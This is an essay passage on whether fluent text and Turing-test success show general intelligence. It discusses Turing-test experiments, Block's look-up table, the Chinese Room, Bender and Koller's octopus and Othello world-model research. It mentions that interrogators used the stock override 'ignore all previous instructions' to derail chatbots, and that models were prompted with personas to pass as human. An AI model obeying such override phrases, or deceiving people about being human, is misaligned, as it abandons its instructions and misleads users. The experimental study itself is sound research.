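Readers can also be too distrustful of text they believe an AI wrote. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites an experiment in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them.

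All these experiments measured trust in particular texts, and participants did not have to judge whether a model was generally intelligent. The results show that smooth, confident prose changes people's estimates even when it adds no information, and there is little reason to think that judgements of general intelligence are unaffected. Using a model for longer may correct some of the error. John Schulman, who led the training work behind ChatGPT, described a recurring cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI and then "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so" (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). He was answering a question about what might prevent superintelligence by 2036, and he was talking about new models in general, not only their conversation.

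### Riley's argument

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, used the neuroscience to argue against the whole approach. His essay in The Verge runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are at their core models of language, built to predict text.
2. Human thinking is largely independent of human language.
3. Therefore "we have little reason to believe" that ever more sophisticated models of language will match or surpass human intelligence.

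He also predicted that AI will always be "a dead-metaphor machine", as Landymore quotes him in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*. He argued that people create new knowledge when they become dissatisfied with their existing metaphors, whereas AI can only remix what we have already put into words.

The conclusion requires a further premise, that a model of language can acquire only the abilities of the brain's language network. That premise is doubtful because people use more than their language network when they write. The last line of a worked sum depends on arithmetic, and the last chapter of a detective story depends on who had the key to the study. A network that must predict those passages will do better if it computes the sum or keeps track of the key. Mahowald and colleagues, who rely on much the same neuroscience as Riley, accept that people convey a great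 deal of reasoning and knowledge through language, and that models can therefore learn some of it. They leave open how much models can learn this way. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a direct reply to Riley, also disputes that neuroscience can rule out thinking in these systems.

A network may fail to learn to reason even when reasoning would help it. Post-training makes this failure less likely. It also undermines Riley's first premise, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to human writing. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's confidence in this method to results from mid-2023. He describes it as unlocking pre-trained models' ability to form their own chains of thought.

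Riley's prediction has fared badly. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Riley could reply that a mathematician took part, or that a proof within existing mathematics is not a new metaphor. But if "remixing" covers a proof that eluded mathematicians for so long, it also covers most of what human mathematicians do.

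The proof is also relevant to a related argument by David Cropley, an engineering professor whom Landymore cites in support of Riley. Cropley holds that the output of a system based on probabilities makes less sense as it becomes more novel, so the system can never be more creative than an average person. That may limit a single draft of a poem, but in mathematics a system can generate many unlikely attempts and use a proof checker to discard those that fail, so it doesn't have to settle for the most probable one.

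The failure of Riley's argument does not prove that text models will reach AGI. Greg Brockman thinks they will, and says the debate over how far they can go is over: "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Roboticists at Brown University disagree in *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*. They call language models sophisticated "calculators" for words and deny that language without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence. Their objection does not rely on aphasia or brain scans and would stand even if Riley were wrong, but it matters only if general intelligence is defined to include acting in the physical world.

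## What passing for human in conversation shows

Good grammar is almost no evidence of general intelligence, but conversation demands more. The other person can change the subject, make a joke or ask for a reason, and the reply has to fit. Many people therefore find a good conversation with a machine hard to dismiss. Their argument runs:

- **P1.** The system converses as well as a person on any topic.
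- **P2.** Such conversation is much more probable if a system has general intelligence than if it lacks it.
- **C.** So the conversation is strong evidence that the system has general intelligence.

The conclusion is only that fluent conversation is evidence of intelligence, so one unintelligent machine that talks well would not refute it. *AI and its consequences for the written word* quotes the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line "what is dimly said is dimly thought". Admirers of ChatGPT in effect assume the inverse, that whatever is clearly said is clearly thought. This doesn't follow from Tegnér's line, but it may still be true, and the question is how often something is clearly said without being clearly thought.

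### From Descartes to Turing

René Descartes made conversation a mark of the mind in his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637. He granted that someone might build a machine that utters words, but he denied that it could give an "appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* puts it. He thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each situation, and that none could hold enough of them. The entry's current version cites archival evidence that Alan Turing knew of this test when he wrote his 1950 paper on thinking machines.

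In Turing's conversation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing thought this format could cover almost any field of human endeavour. In one invented dialogue, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. He compared such questioning to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion".

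Turing meant the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called too meaningless to deserve discussion. He also saw no need to define thinking. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which he said he could probably call it no more than "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

*An analysis of the turing test* (Moor, 1976) argues that if the question "Can machines think?" is meaningless, nobody can judge whether Turing's game is a good replacement for it. We care whether a computer can win the game only because winning might tell us something about thinking. Moor therefore treated the test as a source of inductive evidence. A machine that passes a rigorous test gives us good grounds to infer that it is intelligent, but later discoveries can still overturn the inference. In 2001 Moor defended this reading against the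 common view that the test is an operational definition, which equates being intelligent with passing. Under such a definition, it would be a contradiction to say that a machine passed but isn't intelligent. Moor's reading allows for this possibility, just as a patient can test positive for a disease and be healthy.

### How much a good conversation should change our minds

If the test supplies evidence, we can ask how much. The likelihood ratio gives the answer:

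new odds = old odds × P(fluent conversation | general intelligence) ÷ P(fluent conversation | no general intelligence)

Suppose someone again starts out 10% confident that a system has general intelligence (odds of 1 to 9) and thinks that a system with general intelligence would converse fluently 95% of the time. The result then depends on the other probability:

| Chance of fluency without general intelligence | Likelihood ratio | New probability of general intelligence |
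|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 99% |
| 1% | 95 | 91% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 51% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 12% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that the disagreement is about the figure in the left-hand column. Raising it from 0.1% to 80% removes nearly all the force of the evidence, while lowering the 95% to 50% would hardly change the answer in the first row, which would still be 98%.

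Descartes and Turing had good reason to think it very unlikely that a machine without general intelligence could converse like a person. In their day, only people could talk sensibly about everything, and such a machine could have matched them only by an extraordinary accident. An LLM could do so without such an accident, because its training data include arguments about football, advice on heartbreak and many explanations of sonnets, and training favours whatever internal process predicts them well, whether or not that process is general. Similarly, full marks in an exam are good evidence of ability if the student has never seen the paper, but very poor evidence if the student took it home the week before.

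Training on large amounts of human text raises the chance that a system without general intelligence could pass for human, but doesn't determine what that chance is. If predicting human text so well required general intelligence, the chance would stay low however much text the system had read. Some models from 2023 are evidence against that requirement. GPT-4 could hold a conversation on almost anything, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave it only 27 points out of 100 on their battery of human abilities. For anyone who accepts that battery as a measure of general intelligence, GPT-4 was fluent without being generally intelligent.

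Further impressive conversations with the same model add little evidence of general intelligence, because the same training would explain all of them. Someone who has had a hundred cannot multiply their likelihood ratios as if each conversation were independent evidence.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

P1 is easier to test than P2. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's game with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to question a person and an AI system on a split screen before deciding which was human. The software delayed the AI's replies according to their length so that speed would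 not give it away. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The basic prompt stated that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and it included recent news and a description of the game. The persona prompt added a character to play: an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, so the results show what a well-prepared model can do. For comparison, they also tested the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and GPT-4o with the basic prompt.

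A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the real person. A perfect imitator would win about 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
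| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the human witnesses significantly more often than chance in both groups. LLaMa with the persona did so only on Prolific, though the undergraduates could not reliably tell it from a person. Turing predicted that by about the end of the twentieth century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. That means a win rate of at least 30% for the machine, which GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceeded overall even without a persona.

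The results support P1 for short, casual conversation, but they give reasons to doubt that the test measures intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing any of the model's parameters. GPT-4o can write programs and explain tax law, but it did no better than ELIZA, which can do neither. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real person 73% of the time, which must partly reflect mistaken ideas about how people type.

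GPT-4o's low score may prove little, since a person told to impersonate a Venetian might fail too, and Turing offered the test as a sufficient sign of intelligence, not a necessary one. But it is unclear why passing should count for much when a paragraph about slang can be enough to produce a pass.

The interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, asking about jobs or what the witness had done that day, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the exchange (23%). Ignorance could even make a witness seem human, as when one interrogator picked out the human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know".

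The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators did either, and those who did may simply have been better players. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model can easily imitate it. These are the questions that a model without general intelligence is most likely to answer fluently.

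A single game is also weak evidence. An interrogator would pick a perfect imitator as the human half the time and picks ELIZA 23% of the time, so a win is only about 2.2 times as likely for a perfect imitator as for ELIZA. GPT-4.5's 185 wins in 254 games leave no doubt that it imitates people much better than ELIZA does. But more games cannot settle P2, which concerns whether a system could imitate people that well without general intelligence.

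### Longer conversations and other tests

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit and did not let interrogators finish early. The 205 new Prolific participants completed 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that even with the extra time, GPT-5 won 59% of its games with a persona and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

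The three-party design makes these results more impressive than earlier ones, because the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine and can compare them directly. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants talked to one witness at a time, so they could go wrong by suspecting everyone or no one. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. Interrogators in earlier three-party tests caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

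Critics had already objected to the one-witness experiments. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that restricted conversations hide an AI's subtler weaknesses, and that tuning a model to seem human tests its deception strategies instead of its conversational ability. It concludes that developers can optimize AI for "a very simple version of the Turing test". The 15-minute replication partly answers the objection to restricted conversations but not the one to tuning, since the models still depended on a human-written persona.

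Speech was harder to fake than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges correctly classified 73% of recorded spoken dialogues, and 84% of those between a person and a machine. Nine AI models used as judges averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several classified nearly every dialogue as human.

In the largest project of this kind, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, including word association and estimating colours. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and concluded that the difference between people and AI is shrinking.

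Bergen does not treat passing the test as proof of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the mistakes which helped the models win do not show the mathematical and logical intelligence Turing probably had in mind. He adds that the models can act human but are less able to work out for themselves what acting human requires.

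### Block's look-up table

Long before any machine could pass, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described one that would pass without any intelligence at all. By intelligence he meant thought or reason, a more basic notion than competence across many tasks. Here is how the machine works:

1. Consider every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and typists have a finite speed, so the number of sequences is enormous but finite.
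2. Programmers keep only the sequences that read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. They store all these conversations in the machine.
4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
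5. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine responds sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that no capacity for sensible conversation can define intelligence, because how a system produces its replies also matters.

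Block answers the complaint that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent" with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. Jones plays brilliantly, but once we learn his method we stop thinking he is brilliant, without changing what "brilliant" means. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes part of this, arguing that the lack of intelligence in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

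Block's argument succeeds against a definition because a definition has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginable counterexample is enough. Evidence depends on what is likely to exist, so there the size of the machine matters. Block takes up this objection himself, using the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so on these figures the table would need more entries than there are atoms by the sixth sentence.

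Block suggests ways to shrink the machine. It could store conversations as a tree with one prepared reply to each remark, so that the number of branches depends only on what the interrogator might say. With 50 sentences from the interrogator, that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. The machine could also use Basic English, which has 850 words, or aim only to do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and rambles. He admits that such tricks only delay the combinatorial explosion. His main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition.

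Block's machine could not physically exist, though, so it does not make us any more likely to meet fluency without intelligence. Shieber (2007) develops this reply in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. He grants that passing the test cannot logically prove intelligence, since even random typing might produce an hour of good answers by luck. But he borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a questioner becomes almost certain of something by asking questions that the other side cannot prepare for. Shieber argues that if the machine has to fit in the physical universe, passing can show beyond any practical doubt that it did not simply memorize its answers. He adds that this defeats only Block's argument, and that another argument against the test might still succeed. The best-known candidate is John Searle's Chinese Room argument that manipulating symbols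 cannot amount to understanding.

The same reasoning rules out the look-up table as an explanation of LLMs. By Block's figures, LLaMa-3.1-405B's roughly 4 × 10¹¹ parameters are far too few to store a reply for every conversation of even two sentences. When the model responds sensibly to a new line of questioning, it must be using a more compact procedure that carries over from the cases it trained on. That procedure could be general reasoning or a large collection of narrow methods that work for the things people usually say. Block anticipated the second possibility when he described a hybrid machine that combined a relatively small number of stored conversation trees with ELIZA's bag of tricks.

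The strength of Shieber's reply therefore depends on the questions. A witness that relies on stored phrases is unlikely to find the best opening move in a card game that the interrogator has just invented. It can probably say how its day went, because that question appears countless times in the training text. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked the second kind of question, so their experiment is weaker evidence than the test Shieber has in mind that a witness is more than a collection of habits.

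### What has come true of Turing's prediction

In 1950 Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks the use of words has changed in this way. People keep chatbots as companions, ask them for advice and accept their answers, so in practice they treat chatbots as intelligent. Educated opinion is still divided.

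*Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current LLMs pass it, and current LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that do not think. Rapaport resolves the conflict by arguing that there is no single Turing test, and he traces the disagreement about LLMs to two kinds of judge. In his account, LLMs pass with credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation, notice nothing inhuman and take the system to be intelligent. They fail with incredulous judges, who probe for specific abilities that they think intelligence requires.

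Rapaport lists 18 requirements for human intelligence and argues that LLMs lack many of them, including initiative, concern for truth, plans of their own and the ability to keep learning after training. Parts of the list are already out of date. In January 2026 he described LLMs as purely reactive, but agents now choose their next steps and check their own work on tasks that would take a skilled person a day. He presents the list as research goals that AI could in principle meet, and warns that models may already do some of what he says they cannot.

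Rapaport concludes that Turing's test was about how we would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, not about what intelligence is, and that many of us have reacted to LLMs as Turing expected. He thinks we should treat their output as critically as we should treat other people's, whether or not LLMs are "really" intelligent. In his example, a Google search for the actor David Alan Grier produced an AI overview that merged two people with the same name into one man who was an actor, a comedian and an associate professor of science and technology policy. A reader deciding whether to believe the overview needs to check the facts, and a theory of intelligence would not help.

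Rapaport is right about that reader, but forecasters need to know what a system can do on tasks that are new to it, and the public's reaction is weak evidence of that. Convincing imitation would have changed how people use the word "thinking" whether or not the system had general intelligence.

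## Whether producing text requires understanding it

Good conversation is weaker evidence of general intelligence if a system can produce it without understanding it. There are three well-known arguments that a system can: John Searle's Chinese Room, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus, and the "stochastic parrot". People often cite them together, but each relies on a different definition of understanding. Unlike the other two, Searle's argument implies no limit on what a machine will be able to do.

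### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The programs could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers thought such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this idea by imagining himself doing a program's work.

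He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot tell from meaningless squiggles. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He eventually gets so good at this that his answers match a native speaker's. The argument then runs:

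1. Searle carries out the program, and his answers pass for a native speaker's.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle uses "understanding" to mean knowing what sentences mean, as he does in English but not in Chinese. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French less well than English, and German less well still. But he says a computer's understanding of a story is zero, the same as an adding machine's.

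According to the systems reply, step 2 is true, but the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize all of it, do every step in his head and work outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) responded in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* by calling the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

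Chess illustrates McCarthy's point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that in 1948 Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. If that person memorized the program, his ignorance of chess would not settle whether anything in the room was playing chess. Searle objects that the only reason to credit a second system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. His objection is fair, but the question remains open because the man's ignorance doesn't show that the process lacks understanding either.

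Even if Searle's argument is sound, it has little bearing on general intelligence under most definitions, which are based on performance. Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a test of performance could not distinguish them from a native speaker's. Accepting the argument therefore gives a forecaster no reason to change predictions about what AI will be able to do.

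### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, do expect failures. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers use the expressions to achieve:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding means recovering i from e. If someone says "Open the window!", e is the string of words and i is about an actual window.

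In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, since it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. The reasoning behind the story is:

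1. Meaning connects language to something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form (the words themselves) sees one side of that connection.
3. No amount of form reveals the other side.
4. So the system cannot learn meaning, and a sensitive enough test will expose it.

In 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea for help against a bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice when asked the same kind of question. This shows how much the story depends on the text the octopus has learned from, though it doesn't prove that the models understand. The octopus overheard two people chatting, while an LLM's training text includes survival guides and descriptions of bears.

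Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that the octopus could succeed if it saw enough text. They argue that it would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people constantly think of new things to say. But memorizing is not the only way to succeed, a point that also applies to Block's look-up table.

Bender and Koller's Java example exposes a weakness in step 3. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to execute a program. They call this test patently unfair because the training data doesn't show what any program does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output that code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn some meaning from these tests if its developers equipped it to recognize them, but they count this as partial grounding,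 not pure form. Ordinary text has similar clues, such as questions followed by answers and recipes followed by complaints about the result. If all of these count as grounding, a model trained on the web is not trained only on form.

Step 2 also applies less well than it once did, because the argument explicitly covers only systems trained only to predict strings. Leading models now take in images as well, and agents get feedback from their actions. For example, an agent that deletes a file can no longer open it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, think this weakens the octopus argument, though they note that such feedback reaches the model mostly as text and changes its parameters only if developers train on it.

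### Meaning as relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject step 1. They argue, in van Duijn and colleagues' summary, that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice, a prime number or a quark the way we perceive a coconut, yet we understand the words. Most of what we know about "prime number" is how it relates to "divide", "whole" and "factor", and a model can learn those relations from text.

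Stevan Harnad's dictionary analogy expresses philosophers' standard worry about this view. He compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. That person could work out how all the words relate to each other and still not know which one means rain.

Two experiments described by van Duijn and colleagues suggest that relations between words supply much of their meaning, even for words about things we perceive. In one, the arrangement of colour words inside text-only models resembled the arrangement of colours in human perception. In the other, researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid drawn with text characters. GPT-3 then correctly used direction words that were not among the examples, even after the researchers rotated the grid, but not after they scrambled which word went with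 which direction. A few examples were therefore enough for the model to apply a structure learned from text to a new setting, as long as the setting had the same structure. A person with the Chinese dictionary would be in a similar position after someone showed them what a few of its words referred to.

We can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because we inherited the name from people who used it before us. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that LLMs may inherit the connection between words and what they refer to in the same way, since they learn from the writing of the same community. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

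### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the harms of large language models, such as the spread of prejudice absorbed from web text, but it also explains why people mistake the models' output for meaningful writing. They argue, following Bender and Koller, that the training data contain only form, and add that human communication depends on intending to convey something and modelling what the other person knows and thinks. In their view a language model does neither, so its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They describe it as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

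| | What understanding requires | How well the system writes | What would supply the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese Room** | Knowing what the words mean, as a speaker does | As well as a native speaker | Causal powers equal to a brain's; no program is enough |
| **Octopus** | Recovering what a speaker intends | Well, until the reply depends on the physical world | Data that link words to the world or to speakers' intentions |
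| **Stochastic parrot** | Intending to communicate, with a model of the world and of the reader | Fluently, but the reader supplies the coherence | A system that has these things and answers for the truth of its words |

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* denies that a language model's text is grounded in "any model of the world", and infers this from the training data without looking inside a network. But predicting text can reward a network for modelling whatever the text describes, as with the sum and the detective story that Riley's argument does not account for. Researchers can check whether training actually produces such models.

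### How a network learned the Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a model of the world in a setting where the world is only 64 squares. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times after a player places it, and a list of moves such as "C4, E3, F6" does not record any of these changes. The experiment had four steps:

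1. **Training.** The researchers took a small Transformer with eight layers and trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, or even the information that a board exists.
2. **Checking for memorization.** On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been reciting games it had seen.
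3. **Reading the board.** They trained a probe, a small separate network that receives the first network's internal activity and guesses whether each square is black, white or empty. At the best layer it was wrong for only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong for about 26% when attached to an untrained network, so it was not simply working out the board by itself.
4. **Changing the board.** A probe might find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore altered the activity until the probe reported a different colour for one square, and let the network continue. If it used this internal board, it should now choose moves that would be legal on the altered one.

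To score the last step, the researchers compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. If the legal moves are C4, D3 and F5 and the network's top three are C4, D3 and G6, that counts as two errors, one for missing F5 and one for including G6. Over 1,000 cases the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they did not change the network's activity. For boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The results on those boards are strong evidence that the network does more than store correlations, since it cannot have seen games that led to them.

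In this study, a simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, had got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that it failed because the network records squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. This lets the same rule cover both players. With those labels, the simple probe was right for up to 99.6% of squares, and adding a single vector to each layer's activity was enough to flip a disc.

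Nanda and colleagues also found that the internal board does not fully explain the network's behavior. From about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. But altering the internal board still changed the network's late moves as expected, which suggests that it uses several methods at once.

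*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) returned to the question using 132,588 championship games and about 23.8 million synthetic ones. It defines a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure, and concludes that models trained on Othello learn the structure and rules of the game.

### World models in language models

The world that LLMs write about is much larger than Othello and lacks its exact rules, but researchers have found comparable structures in some LLMs. A 2025 study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the model first activates an internal representation of Texas and then gets from Texas to Austin. They also cite a 2024 study in which a simple probe used activity in the middle of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to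 classify clear-cut statements as true or false with 94% accuracy.

Other results suggest that models can predict accurately without understanding what they predict. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. Van Duijn and colleagues report that these models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when routes included valid but unusual detours. A street map reconstructed from their predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. In a follow-up, models trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths accurately but didn't learn anything like Newton's law of gravity that would carry over to new problems.

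Van Duijn and colleagues reconcile Manhattan with Othello by looking at the training data. Random games reach all corners of Othello, while sensible taxi routes, like expert games, cover only a small part of what is possible. In Vafa's tests, an Othello model trained on random games had a coherent picture of the game, and one trained on championship games did not. The original experiment had already hinted at this:

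| Othello network trained on | Illegal top choices | Squares misread by the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |

Coverage may not be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues had about 180 times as many random games as championship games for training. More text might therefore fill some of the gaps in an LLM's picture of the world. But ordinary writing doesn't resemble random play, however much of it there is, because people write down what they find worth mentioning. Van Duijn and colleagues expect such data to produce "a collection of partly inconsistent sketches" instead of a full map.

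A network has a "world model" in the weak sense if researchers can read the state of the world from its activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, influence what the network does and work in new situations. The Othello network trained on random games comes close to the strong sense, but most of the evidence for LLMs supports only the weak one. That evidence also comes mainly from small models and narrow tasks, because researchers need access to the parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues found almost no work of this kind on LLM agents.

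The claim that networks trained to predict sequences learn "only surface statistics" is therefore false for Othello, and for the parts of LLMs where researchers have found internal models that affect the output. But the Othello network also shows how far a world model can be from general intelligence. It tracks the board almost perfectly, but it cannot play any other game, and it doesn't play to win at Othello because its training rewarded only legal moves.

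An LLM could contain thousands of separate world models, such as models of state capitals, rhymes and kinship terms, and still be unable to build a new one for an unfamiliar problem. It would be doing more than parroting text, but it would not have general intelligence. Finding one more world model inside a network does little to rule out this possibility.

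## Tests that ask for more than fluent text

Conversation rarely shows whether a model can handle an unfamiliar problem, so researchers have built tests that a model cannot pass just by writing plausible sentences.

### What such a test needs

The problems have to be new, because contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can inflate its score considerably. Suppose a model can solve half the problems of some kind, but 40 of the 100 on a test were in its training data with their answers. It can score 70 by reproducing those 40 answers and solving half of the other 60 problems. Deveci and Ataman (2025) think contamination is one likely reason, alongside real improvement, that models keep reaching top marks on new benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

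Tests should score the result rather than the wording, because a language model may give a coherent and confident explanation without being equally competent at the task, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns. Competence is harder to fake when the answer must be a number, a working program or a finished drawing.

Varying the surface details of a problem also helps. If a model solves a puzzle about trains but fails when the same puzzle is about ferries, it was probably relying on familiarity with the train version.

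Finally, the test should require long chains of steps, each depending on the ones before. A system that gets 95% of steps right, and never notices its mistakes, completes 50 steps without an error only 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with exceptions, plans a test of this kind. Its 66 scenarios start with simple exclusions and go on to exceptions, exceptions to those exceptions, and so on.

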